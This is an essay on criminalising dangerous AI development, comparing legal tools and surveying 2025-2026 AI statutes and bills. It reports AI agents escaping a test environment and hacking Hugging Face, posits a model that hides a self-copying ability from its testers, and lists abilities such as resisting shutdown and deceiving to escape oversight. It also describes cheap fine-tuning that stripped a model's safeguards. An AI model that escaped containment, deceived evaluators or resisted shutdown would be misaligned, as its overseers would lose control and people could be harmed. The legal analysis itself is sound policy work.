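# Whether and when criminal law should restrict dangerous AI research

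## What criminal law adds to other ways of restricting AI

Under criminal law, a state prosecutes people, and sometimes companies, and punishes those a court convicts. Legislatures use it against killing and theft, and also against conduct that usually hurts nobody, such as drunk driving. Whether they should use it against the development of advanced artificial intelligence is a newer question, prompted by concern about catastrophe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evade its developer's control. Some researchers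 fear much worse outcomes, including human extinction.

*Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda by eight legal scholars, lists whether criminal sanctions suit AI development among the problems still to solve. Criminalisation means making conduct an offence for which a court can convict and punish a person. The state can also fine companies, refuse them a licence or let victims sue them, so the case for criminalisation depends on what it adds to those measures.

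### Four kinds of law

Under civil law, someone who has suffered a loss sues whoever caused it for compensation. The claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. This often includes showing that the defendant was careless, though under strict civil liability causing the loss is enough. An agency or an attorney general can fine a company without a claimant for breaking a rule, such as a duty to file a report. Under licensing, nobody may begin the activity until an authority has approved it, and the authority can attach conditions or withdraw its approval. In a criminal case, the state brings the charge, must generally prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask the court to send the defendant to prison.

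Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct. A conviction can also support orders that restrain a company by making it withdraw a model, or reform it by making it run a supervised compliance programme. Slabe slightly overstates the contrast with damages, because a civil court that finds negligence also faults the defendant's conduct. Regulators can also hold powers to restrain and reform companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A government that wants only to halt a training run can do so by administrative order. Criminal law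 becomes relevant when the company ignores the order, or when the government wants to condemn the conduct as wrong.

Prison and personal liability are harder to reproduce by other means. A company can budget for a fine, and its shareholders bear the cost, but a chief executive sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally. Under workplace manslaughter offences introduced in Australia, when negligence causes a death at work, the employer faces a fine in the tens of millions and its officers face up to 25 years in prison.

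The state can also prosecute when the victim prefers not to sue, and a case from July 2026 shows why that could matter. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, with reduced safeguards. The agents broke out of their isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. But on his analysis, prosecutors had no offence that clearly fitted. A human who did the same would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person, and in both the United States and England a company's guilt normally depends on a human with a guilty mind. The power to prosecute without a complaint is therefore of little use in such cases until legislatures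 create an offence that covers them.

### One laboratory, four kinds of law

Suppose a laboratory is training a large model. Halfway through, its engineers find signs that the model can copy itself to outside computers and hides this ability during tests. The head of research writes to the directors that she suspects the laboratory could not stop the model if it tried to escape. The directors read her memo and let the training finish.

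| | Before any harm | After harm | If no harm ever occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civil damages** | Someone under threat may ask a judge for an injunction, but must usually show that the harm is likely and close | Victims sue, and recover at most what the company owns and its insurers cover | Normally no claim, because nobody has a loss |
| **Regulatory fines** | A fine for a missed report, a false statement or a broken safety plan | The same fines, perhaps at a higher level | The same fines, if the rule does not depend on harm |
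| **Licensing** | The authority refuses, suspends or attaches conditions | The authority revokes the licence | The authority can still suspend or revoke for a breach of conditions |
| **Criminal law** | A prosecution, if the training itself or defiance of an order is an offence | A prosecution for an offence such as manslaughter, if the state can prove cause and fault | A prosecution, but only for an offence that does not require harm |

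Remedies that apply only after harm has occurred are least effective for the largest harms. If a laboratory is worth $10 billion and its model does $1 trillion of damage, the victims recover about one cent per dollar lost, insurance aside. If the model ends civilisation, no courts will be left to hear their claims. We therefore need to consider what the state can do in the other two columns, where the effect of criminal law depends almost wholly on how the legislature has drafted the offence.

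An offence begins with conduct, which here is letting the training continue. Most serious offences also have a fault element, the state of mind the prosecution must prove: intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. The directors did not intend a disaster, and they suspected the danger but did not know of it. The natural charge is therefore recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A legislature could instead drop the fault element and impose strict criminal liability, but Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined this to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Strict liability is therefore a poor basis for a long prison term.

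Causing death by careless driving, a familiar example from traffic law, is a result offence, which means that it is complete only when somebody has died. Manslaughter is also a result offence, and so is the new corporate offence that Slabe proposes. Under that proposal, a court would convict a developer whose AI system caused harm above a set threshold, unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A prosecutor could not charge any of these offences if the laboratory's model never got out, however alarming the memo was.

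A person commits an endangerment offence by creating a risk, whether or not harm follows. Some of these offences require concrete endangerment, which means the prosecution must prove that the defendant actually put someone in danger, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend and forces an oncoming car off the road. Such a case against the directors would be very hard to win, because the state would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this particular model could have escaped and hurt people, and the defence would call respected experts to deny it.

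Drunk driving is an offence of abstract endangerment, which means the legislature forbids a type of conduct because it is generally dangerous. The prosecution proves how much alcohol was in the driver's blood, and the driver cannot escape conviction by showing that the road was empty. A parallel rule for AI might forbid anyone to train a model above a certain amount of computing power without approved containment. The trial would be simple because the court would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous. The legislature would already have decided that, by majority vote and under no standard of proof. It had decades of accident figures for drunk driving, but no such figures exist for a model that cannot be contained, so much of the dispute that an abstract offence keeps out of the courtroom moves to the debate over whether to pass the law.

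Driving while disqualified is a different kind of offence, because it consists of defying a court's ban, even if the driver handles the car perfectly well. It is an example of a criminal backstop, which punishes people for defying a licence, an order or a reporting duty rather than for the underlying activity. If a regulator had ordered the directors to stop and they had carried on, the prosecution would need to prove the order, their knowledge of it and the continued training, but nothing about the model. A backstop therefore requires the state to already have a regulator with the power to give such orders and the competence to give them at the right moment. In the laboratory's case no such order existed, so under a pure backstop the directors would have committed no crime.

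### Which part of AI work

"AI research" covers activities that differ greatly in how directly they can lead to harm. Publishing an algorithm describes a method, which poses no danger until someone else builds with it. A training experiment uses computing power to produce a new model, and the developer may not know what the model can do until the run is over. The developer then has the model weights, the numbers that allow the model to be run and copied, so anyone who steals the weights has the model. Deploying a system means letting people use it, commonly over the internet, where the developer can monitor its use and switch it off.

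A developer that releases a model's weights to the public gives up control over them, and no later order to the developer can recall the copies others have made. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes a 2023 experiment with a model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million and fitted with safeguards. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent roughly $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the model then answered a question it had previously refused, about obtaining a pandemic influenza virus. The article also notes that a leading model such as Meta's Llama 2 was a file of about 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary household connection could download in a little over an hour.

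A criminal law that defines these activities vaguely may not cover the conduct it is meant to restrict. In New York's statute, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, except when this is mainly to develop or evaluate it. A crime of dangerous deployment with that definition would not have covered OpenAI's test in July 2026, because the company was running the agents internally. Slabe avoids this gap by defining deployment to include a company's own internal use, which could expose a laboratory's directors to prosecution months before launch.

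### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

The main statutes on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) rely mainly on civil and administrative sanctions. The first American one was California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can recover in court (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, 2026). A large developer incurs a penalty by failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a forbidden false statement, or breaking its own published safety framework.

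New York's legislature first set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The statute exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It has the same maximums as New York's amended act, and under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* they also apply to a developer that skips the yearly independent audit. Neither act gives private citizens a right to sue.

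Both states also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The two acts require the statement to list names, addresses, major owners and contact details. Unlike a licensing rule, this requirement does not limit what a developer may train once it has filed. In Illinois the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a full year's penalty is less than 0.1 per cent of any such firm's revenue.

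The European Union's AI Act carries heavier fines. Article 101, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so criminal law is not alone in requiring fault. The same fine applies to a provider that fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, so the Act's penalty for defiance at this level is also financial.

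These statutes would do little about the invented laboratory. An attorney general could seek a penalty if its directors had broken their own safety framework, but there might be no breach if the framework allowed what they did. The duty to report is also narrow. Under New York's text, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer outside a test can count if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Slabe cites an analysis in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in.

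Little of this changed in the last months of 2026. The federal government tried to override state AI laws mainly through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors is reworking it so that it would not override stricter state laws. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, the Associated Press reported at the time. Only pending proposals go further. One of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would allow prison terms of up to 20 years.

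Imprisoning the laboratory's directors would therefore go far beyond anything in these statutes. In the version where the model stays where it is, they have killed nobody, defied no order and perhaps broken no rule. They went ahead despite suspecting a danger that other experts would have denied. Whether prison is justified when the danger has not materialised depends on the danger itself, what the directors knew about it and what other ways there were to stop them.

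## Bills and laws that make AI development a crime

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the directors of the hypothetical laboratory could go to prison even if their model never escaped. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later. It would permanently ban some AI systems and pause work on a larger group, which would need federal approval after the pause. Most other AI offences, proposed or enacted, are much narrower.

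### What the Act would forbid

The bill prohibits building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill also forbids acquiring and distributing such a system. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, also lists owning and funding one, which would extend the ban to investors and to anyone who keeps a copy of the weights.

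The permanent ban also covers systems that have what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The fullest list is in Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, an article from the Spanish technology press. It gives six abilities:

- speeding up AI research substantially
- getting into protected infrastructure without permission
- resisting shutdown
- helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
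- improving itself autonomously
- deceiving people in order to escape human oversight

Some existing systems may already have several of these abilities. In their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reposted, the sponsors wrote that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the precursor clause would apply to models already in use on the day the law took effect, whether or not anyone had built a superintelligence. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). How much the bill would stop therefore depends on how strong an ability must be to count, and on the meaning of words such as "substantially".

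The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, meaning those whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. A developer with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, would reach it in about 29 days if each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is a realistic rate. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $14 million, which many companies besides the few leading developers could easily afford.

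During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through further training) an advanced system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Teknófilo reports one exception, for work that removes precursor abilities or disables the system. Read literally, the ban would stop a developer from retraining a model to correct biased medical advice. It would also affect people who never train a large model themselves. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B and released its weights in 2024, so a student who fine-tuned a downloaded copy would be modifying an advanced system.

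The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. A president who made no appointments, or a Congress that did not fund the department, could prolong it indefinitely.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public deployment. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. At this stage the bill would begin to resemble ordinary licensing backed by criminal penalties, because an official would have examined the project and a developer could ask what the rules allowed. The permanent ban would still apply.

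### Who could go to prison

According to Teknófilo, people with decision-making roles in authorised companies and people outside those companies could face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly broke the relevant provisions. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry, with a right of review and possible exemptions for whistleblowers. The bill would also protect people from retaliation for reporting violations.

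The directors of the invented laboratory fit the first group. Their model hid an ability during tests, which resembles deception to escape oversight, and they had read the head of research's memo. The prosecution would have to prove that the model had the forbidden characteristic and that the directors consciously disregarded a substantial risk that it did, but not that the model could have escaped and hurt someone. In the previous section's terms, this is abstract endangerment with a fault element added.

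The division between decision-makers and other staff spares junior programmers who had no power to stop the project. But it also means that an engineer who knowingly helps to train a forbidden system at an authorised company would lose their career, while a student who recklessly fine-tunes one at home could face 20 years in prison. An outsider has no charter to lose and no supervisor to intervene, which is a reason to have some penalty for outsiders but does not explain why the less blameworthy person should face the heavier one.

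Companies that break the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation, subject to appeal. HK01 reports that they could also be forcibly dissolved, and the sponsors speak of a "corporate death penalty". Without forfeiture, a liquidator would normally try to sell a dissolved company's model weights, which would be among its most valuable assets.

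Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a prosecutor under this bill must first persuade the jury that a computer system counts as superintelligent, without the kind of physical evidence available in a nuclear case, such as a device or enriched uranium.

### Two definitions and one model

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published two definitions of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first one-page summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release of 23 September described a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains". The second part of the definition changed less. The first version gave "overthrowing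 or undermining" the US government as an example of disempowerment, and the later one kept only overthrowing it.

The later wording looks much narrower because a system that only equals humans no longer qualifies, and surpassing them in many fields is not enough. The release also left out systems that someone could easily modify, but Teknófilo reports that the bill as introduced still covers them, so the narrowing is smaller than the release suggests.

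OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of the two definitions because the company began releasing it on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. If Astra roughly matches human ability across most intellectual work, it would probably be illegal under the first definition, which includes systems that only match people. It might be legal under the second, which requires a system to exceed them.

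To decide whether it matches people, exceeds them or does neither, a court would need measurements and a human standard to compare them with. Suppose experts test a model like Astra on 100 kinds of intellectual work and obtain these results, which are invented:

| Human standard | Model matches or exceeds | Model exceeds | First definition | Later definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | Met | Met |
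| Qualified professional | 65 of 100 | 45 of 100 | Probably met | Not met |
| Best living specialist | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 | Disputable | Not met |

The directors' conviction could therefore depend on whether "human" means an average adult or a professional, and neither published summary defines the word. The prosecution would argue for the average adult, since most humans are not lawyers or chemists. The defence would answer that a calculator beats the average adult at arithmetic, so Congress must have meant something more capable by "superintelligence".

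Counting domains instead of tasks can reverse the result again. Suppose the 100 tasks fall into ten domains of ten, and the model beats professionals at six tasks in each of six domains and at nine tasks in the other four domains combined. It wins at only 45 tasks, but at most of the tasks in six of the ten domains. The bill, as Stan reports it, refers to "most domains or tasks", so a prosecutor could choose the count that favoured conviction. The result would also depend on who defined the domains, since law could be one domain, or contracts, tax and criminal procedure could be three.

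The court would also have to decide what the "system" was. A language model usually performs better with software that lets it search the web, store notes and run programs. If the developer tests the bare model and a customer adds that software, the prosecution and the defence could each have accurate scores, but for different systems. Speed and cost raise a further question, because a model that does average legal work a thousand times faster than a lawyer exceeds human performance in speed but not in quality.

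A law could also cover AI systems that someone could easily modify. American gun law has long taken a similar approach by defining "firearm" to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that applied this definition to some kits of gun parts. The justices considered one kit from which a beginner had made a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. For AI, a court could similarly consider the money, skill and time that a modification takes. The $200 of extra training that removed the safeguards from Meta's model would surely count as easy. It is much harder to say whether $1 million of further training is "easy" for a model that cost $500 million, since that is 0.2 per cent of the original cost but more than most people could pay.

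The disempowerment part of the definition would be even harder to prove. No system has overthrown the US government, and nobody can fully test whether one could. Experts would have to infer the ability from smaller demonstrations, such as success in hacking exercises, and a jury would have to accept that inference beyond reasonable doubt. Proving recklessness would not be enough, because recklessness concerns what the defendant thought about the system, and the prosecution would also have to prove that the system met the definition.

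A prosecutor who could choose between charges would choose the precursor offence. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they showed that they could enter protected systems without permission, and investigators could reconstruct this from records. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar also said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human input. More cases would therefore probably depend on the list of precursors than on the definition of superintelligence.

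The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025, treats a system as superintelligent only if it meets three conditions. It must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, match or exceed people across most domains, and have the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control. Sanders and Casar's definition requires only one of its two conditions. Hawley's bill relies on fines rather than prison. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* reports fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not comply with the bill's testing programme. Over a year that is at least $365 million, a thousand times the Illinois penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement.

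### Vagueness and three possible cures

American courts strike down a criminal law as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to choose their targets. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court used this rule to strike down a California statute that required people stopped on the street to produce "credible and reliable" identification. The statute did not define that standard, so each police officer decided what met it.

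A defendant under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could make the same complaint about "most domains". *Johnson v. United States* (2015) would also help the defence. There the Court struck down a sentencing provision for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury", partly because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its danger. A court estimating whether a system could disempower humanity would also be judging events that had not happened.

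But the Court in *Johnson* distinguished statutes that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct, and in an AI case the jury would have a real system to examine. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court also accepted that a fault requirement can reduce vagueness and that businesses can often ask a regulator what a rule means. A recklessness requirement would protect a developer who had no reason to suspect that its model was forbidden, but it would do less for one who knew every test score and could not tell whether those scores made the model illegal.

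Congress could instead rewrite the offence around something measurable. A compute threshold is the clearest option, since a developer can count operations before a run starts and stop before it reaches the limit. But the number of operations is a poor guide to danger. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today will take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, well below the threshold. The secretary could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

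Capability tests measure the danger more directly. Congress or the department could name a set of tests and a forbidden score, and a trial would then decide whether the model had reached that score. The 1994 US assault weapons ban similarly named particular guns and listed features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed the listed features and kept selling very similar rifles. An AI developer could likewise train a model to score just under the limit, and a model that deceives its testers might do so without being told to. The developer may also learn the score only after building the system, so a fair offence would have to punish what the developer did next, or its failure to test at set points during training.

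The third option is to let the department write detailed rules and make breaking them a crime. Congress may do this within limits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of controlled substances, which made it a crime to manufacture them. The department can update such rules as the technology changes, and developers can read them in advance. The drawback is that officials, not elected legislators, decide much of what people go to prison for, and a new administration can narrow or broaden the crime without a vote in Congress.

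Earlier proposals had combined regulation with criminal penalties. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published model legislation that would create a federal agency to issue permits for the riskiest AI work and would make serious breaches a crime. That same year, in a report commissioned by the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended limits on computing power and raised the possibility of prison for publishing the weights of powerful models.

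Of the three, agency rules seem the most workable basis for a long prison sentence, provided the department issues them before the conduct and prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew of the rules or consciously ignored the risk of breaking them. The department could use a compute threshold to determine who must apply for approval and tests to determine whether to grant it, so the jury would never have to define superintelligence. The permanent ban, as its sponsors describe it, would instead apply its central terms directly to the accused.

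The term "superintelligence" has also become less clear. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for what they had called artificial intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute but requires a White House adviser to propose a legal definition by late November. A definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would govern prosecutions under it, but Congress could still end up using nearly the same term for all AI and for the kind it makes it a crime to build.

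### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI. He expects superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Both statements support stopping the work, but neither man, as quoted, explains why the state should imprison people who continue it. Someone could accept both statements and still prefer licensing with heavy fines.

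The sponsors argue that compulsion is needed because voluntary promises have failed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to halt or delay work if their safeguards fell behind, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to honour this. Casar added that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison supports regulation more than imprisonment, since a food truck that fails an inspection normally loses its permit.

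Critics reject the bill to different degrees. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that his group preferred "a more measured approach". Trump rejects the aim itself and told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. Others fear that the United States would fall behind China, a concern that applies to any effective American pause, whatever the penalty for breaking it. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated nuclear arms control as adversaries, and the bill would direct the government to seek similar agreements on AI.

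The bill is still in committee. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee, and the House version, H.R. 10538, to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, called on the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress. If the president vetoed the bill, both houses would need two-thirds majorities to override the veto.

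### Narrower offences

Britain also has a proposal for a general ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It is a private member's bill, and very few of those become law.

The British government has taken a much narrower approach to AI tools for producing images of child sexual abuse. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers only tools made or adapted for that use, so it includes a model fine-tuned for the purpose but not a general image model that could produce such images if misused. The court has to examine what the tool is for, which the training images and the seller's advertisements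 will often show. Purpose would be a poor test for superintelligence, because no laboratory trains a model in order to disempower humanity.

The same bill shows why a prohibition may need an exception for testing. A developer that tests whether its model can produce abuse images risks creating illegal images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations run such tests. A general ban on dangerous capabilities would create the same problem on a larger scale, because safety researchers sometimes build models that deceive or resist shutdown in order to study how to prevent such behaviour.

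Italy narrows the offence by requiring a concrete danger instead. Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, gave the government twelve months to adopt decrees on AI, including new offences of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must be intentional or negligent and must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The law leaves the penalties to the decrees. These offences don't require lawmakers to define a forbidden system, but the concrete danger would be very hard to prove against the directors of the invented laboratory, for the reasons given earlier. They suit a factory that runs an untested AI controller beside its workers much better than a laboratory whose model might one day escape.

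As filed, Tennessee's SB 1493, a bill for the 2026 session, would make it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or homicide, provide emotional support through open-ended conversations, or act as a companion. A Class A felony in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. The bill covers a narrow subject and requires knowledge, which is harder to prove than recklessness, but the penalty still seems disproportionate. The maximum is three times that of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and many people would regard some of the conduct as harmless or even kind.

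In January 2025, Hawley introduced his first AI bill of the year, S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025). Its stated purpose is to amend the federal criminal code to prohibit US persons from advancing AI capabilities within China. Its bans on importing and exporting AI technology carry the penalties of American export-control law, which allow up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Because the bill's restrictions depend on where and with whom people work, a court would not have to measure the technology's abilities, but the bill would treat a harmless translation program and a dangerous model the same way.

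The main provisions compare as follows:

| Measure | Forbidden conduct | Fault | Danger to be proved | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, permanent ban** (US bill) | Developing or deploying superintelligence or a system with precursor abilities | Recklessness | None beyond the system's abilities | 20 years |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause** (US bill) | Training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above 10^25 operations | Recklessness | None | 20 years |
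| **Crime and Policing Bill** (UK) | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made for child abuse images | Depends on the act; the tool's purpose must be shown | None | 5 years |
| **Law 132/2025** (Italy) | Failing to adopt or update AI safety measures | Intention or negligence | Concrete danger to life, safety or state security | Left to government decrees |
| **SB 1493** (Tennessee bill, as filed) | Training AI to encourage suicide or homicide, or to act as a companion | Knowledge | None | 60 years |
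| **S. 321** (US bill) | Importing AI technology from China or exporting it there | Wilfulness | None | 20 years |

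## Punishing people for creating a risk

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish people even if they had hurt nobody. Discussions of whether a state may do this usually start from the harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. Mill held that the state may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. An AI system that escapes and kills people clearly causes harm, but it is less clear what the principle implies for the directors of the invented laboratory, who ignored a warning but whose model did not escape.

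### Two readings of the harm principle

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, find two ideas in Mill's text. The first is that the state has a good reason to forbid conduct if forbidding it would prevent harm. The second is that the forbidden conduct must itself be harmful, or at least dangerous. The two ideas usually lead to the same result, but they conflict over a driver who knows from tests that she drives perfectly well with slightly more alcohol in her blood than the law allows. She endangers nobody, but punishing her may still save lives, because a limit without exceptions is easier to enforce and gives overconfident drivers no excuse.

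An AI company that trusts its own containment will see itself as that driver and complain that a ban on large training runs punishes it for its competitors' carelessness. A government that justifies the ban as harm prevention can accept that the company is careful and still keep the ban. If punishment requires the conduct itself to be dangerous, the government must show that this company's training was dangerous.

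Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, wrote the standard modern treatment of the subject, *Harm to Others* (1984). He held that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided no other means would work equally well with less damage to other values. This condition is a version of the last-resort principle, which holds that the state should use criminal law only where less severe means would fail. If a regulator could stop the directors just as reliably by withdrawing a licence, Feinberg's reason for a criminal law would no longer apply.

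Feinberg added a rule for conduct that might cause harm. The legislature weighs the gravity of the harm, its probability, and the conduct's value to the person doing it and to everyone else. The graver the harm, the less probable it has to be to justify a ban. People may reasonably run more risk when the conduct is more valuable. An ambulance driver with a dying patient may go through a red light, but a teenager racing a friend may not, even if the danger to other traffic is the same.

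For the directors, the possible harm is extremely grave, so even a low probability could be enough to justify prohibiting the training. A new model might speed up medical research, but the directors could have paused for some months to test the containment and then finished the training, so the value to be weighed is only that of having the model those months sooner. Feinberg's rule does not supply the probability, though. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in a billion can both apply the rule correctly and disagree about whether to allow the training.

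### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that being at risk is itself a harm. People prefer not to be at risk, she argued, so exposing them to a risk makes them worse off. If she is right, the directors harmed people even though the model never got out, and punishing the directors would satisfy either reading of Mill.

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, tests the view with the case of a woman who is asleep when her housemate plays Russian roulette with her. The gun does not fire, and the housemate never does it again. If the woman finds out, she may be frightened and buy a lock for her door, which are ordinary harms. If she never finds out, the housemate has still done something seriously wrong, but it is hard to say how the woman is worse off.

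Bowen concludes that the sleeper isn't harmed. People normally want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury, just as a skier wants snow because he wants to ski. If it snows and the skier stays at home, the snow has done him no good. Likewise, exposing someone to a risk they wanted to avoid does them no harm if the injury never comes. A few people may object to risk itself, but the housemate's act would be just as wrong if the sleeper were not one of them.

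The legal philosopher John Oberdiek offers a different defence, based on autonomy. He compares a risk to a hidden trap, which takes away the option of stepping safely on that spot, even from people who never go near it. Bowen replies that a baby has no autonomous choices to lose, yet playing Russian roulette with a baby is no better than playing it with an adult.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defends the narrower claim that shooting at someone and missing treats them as a target, which sets back their interest in dignity even if they are in a coma. The argument works best for people who intend harm. Placani accepts that reckless risks may also damage dignity but leaves open which ones do, so her account does not settle the case of the directors, who wanted nothing to go wrong.

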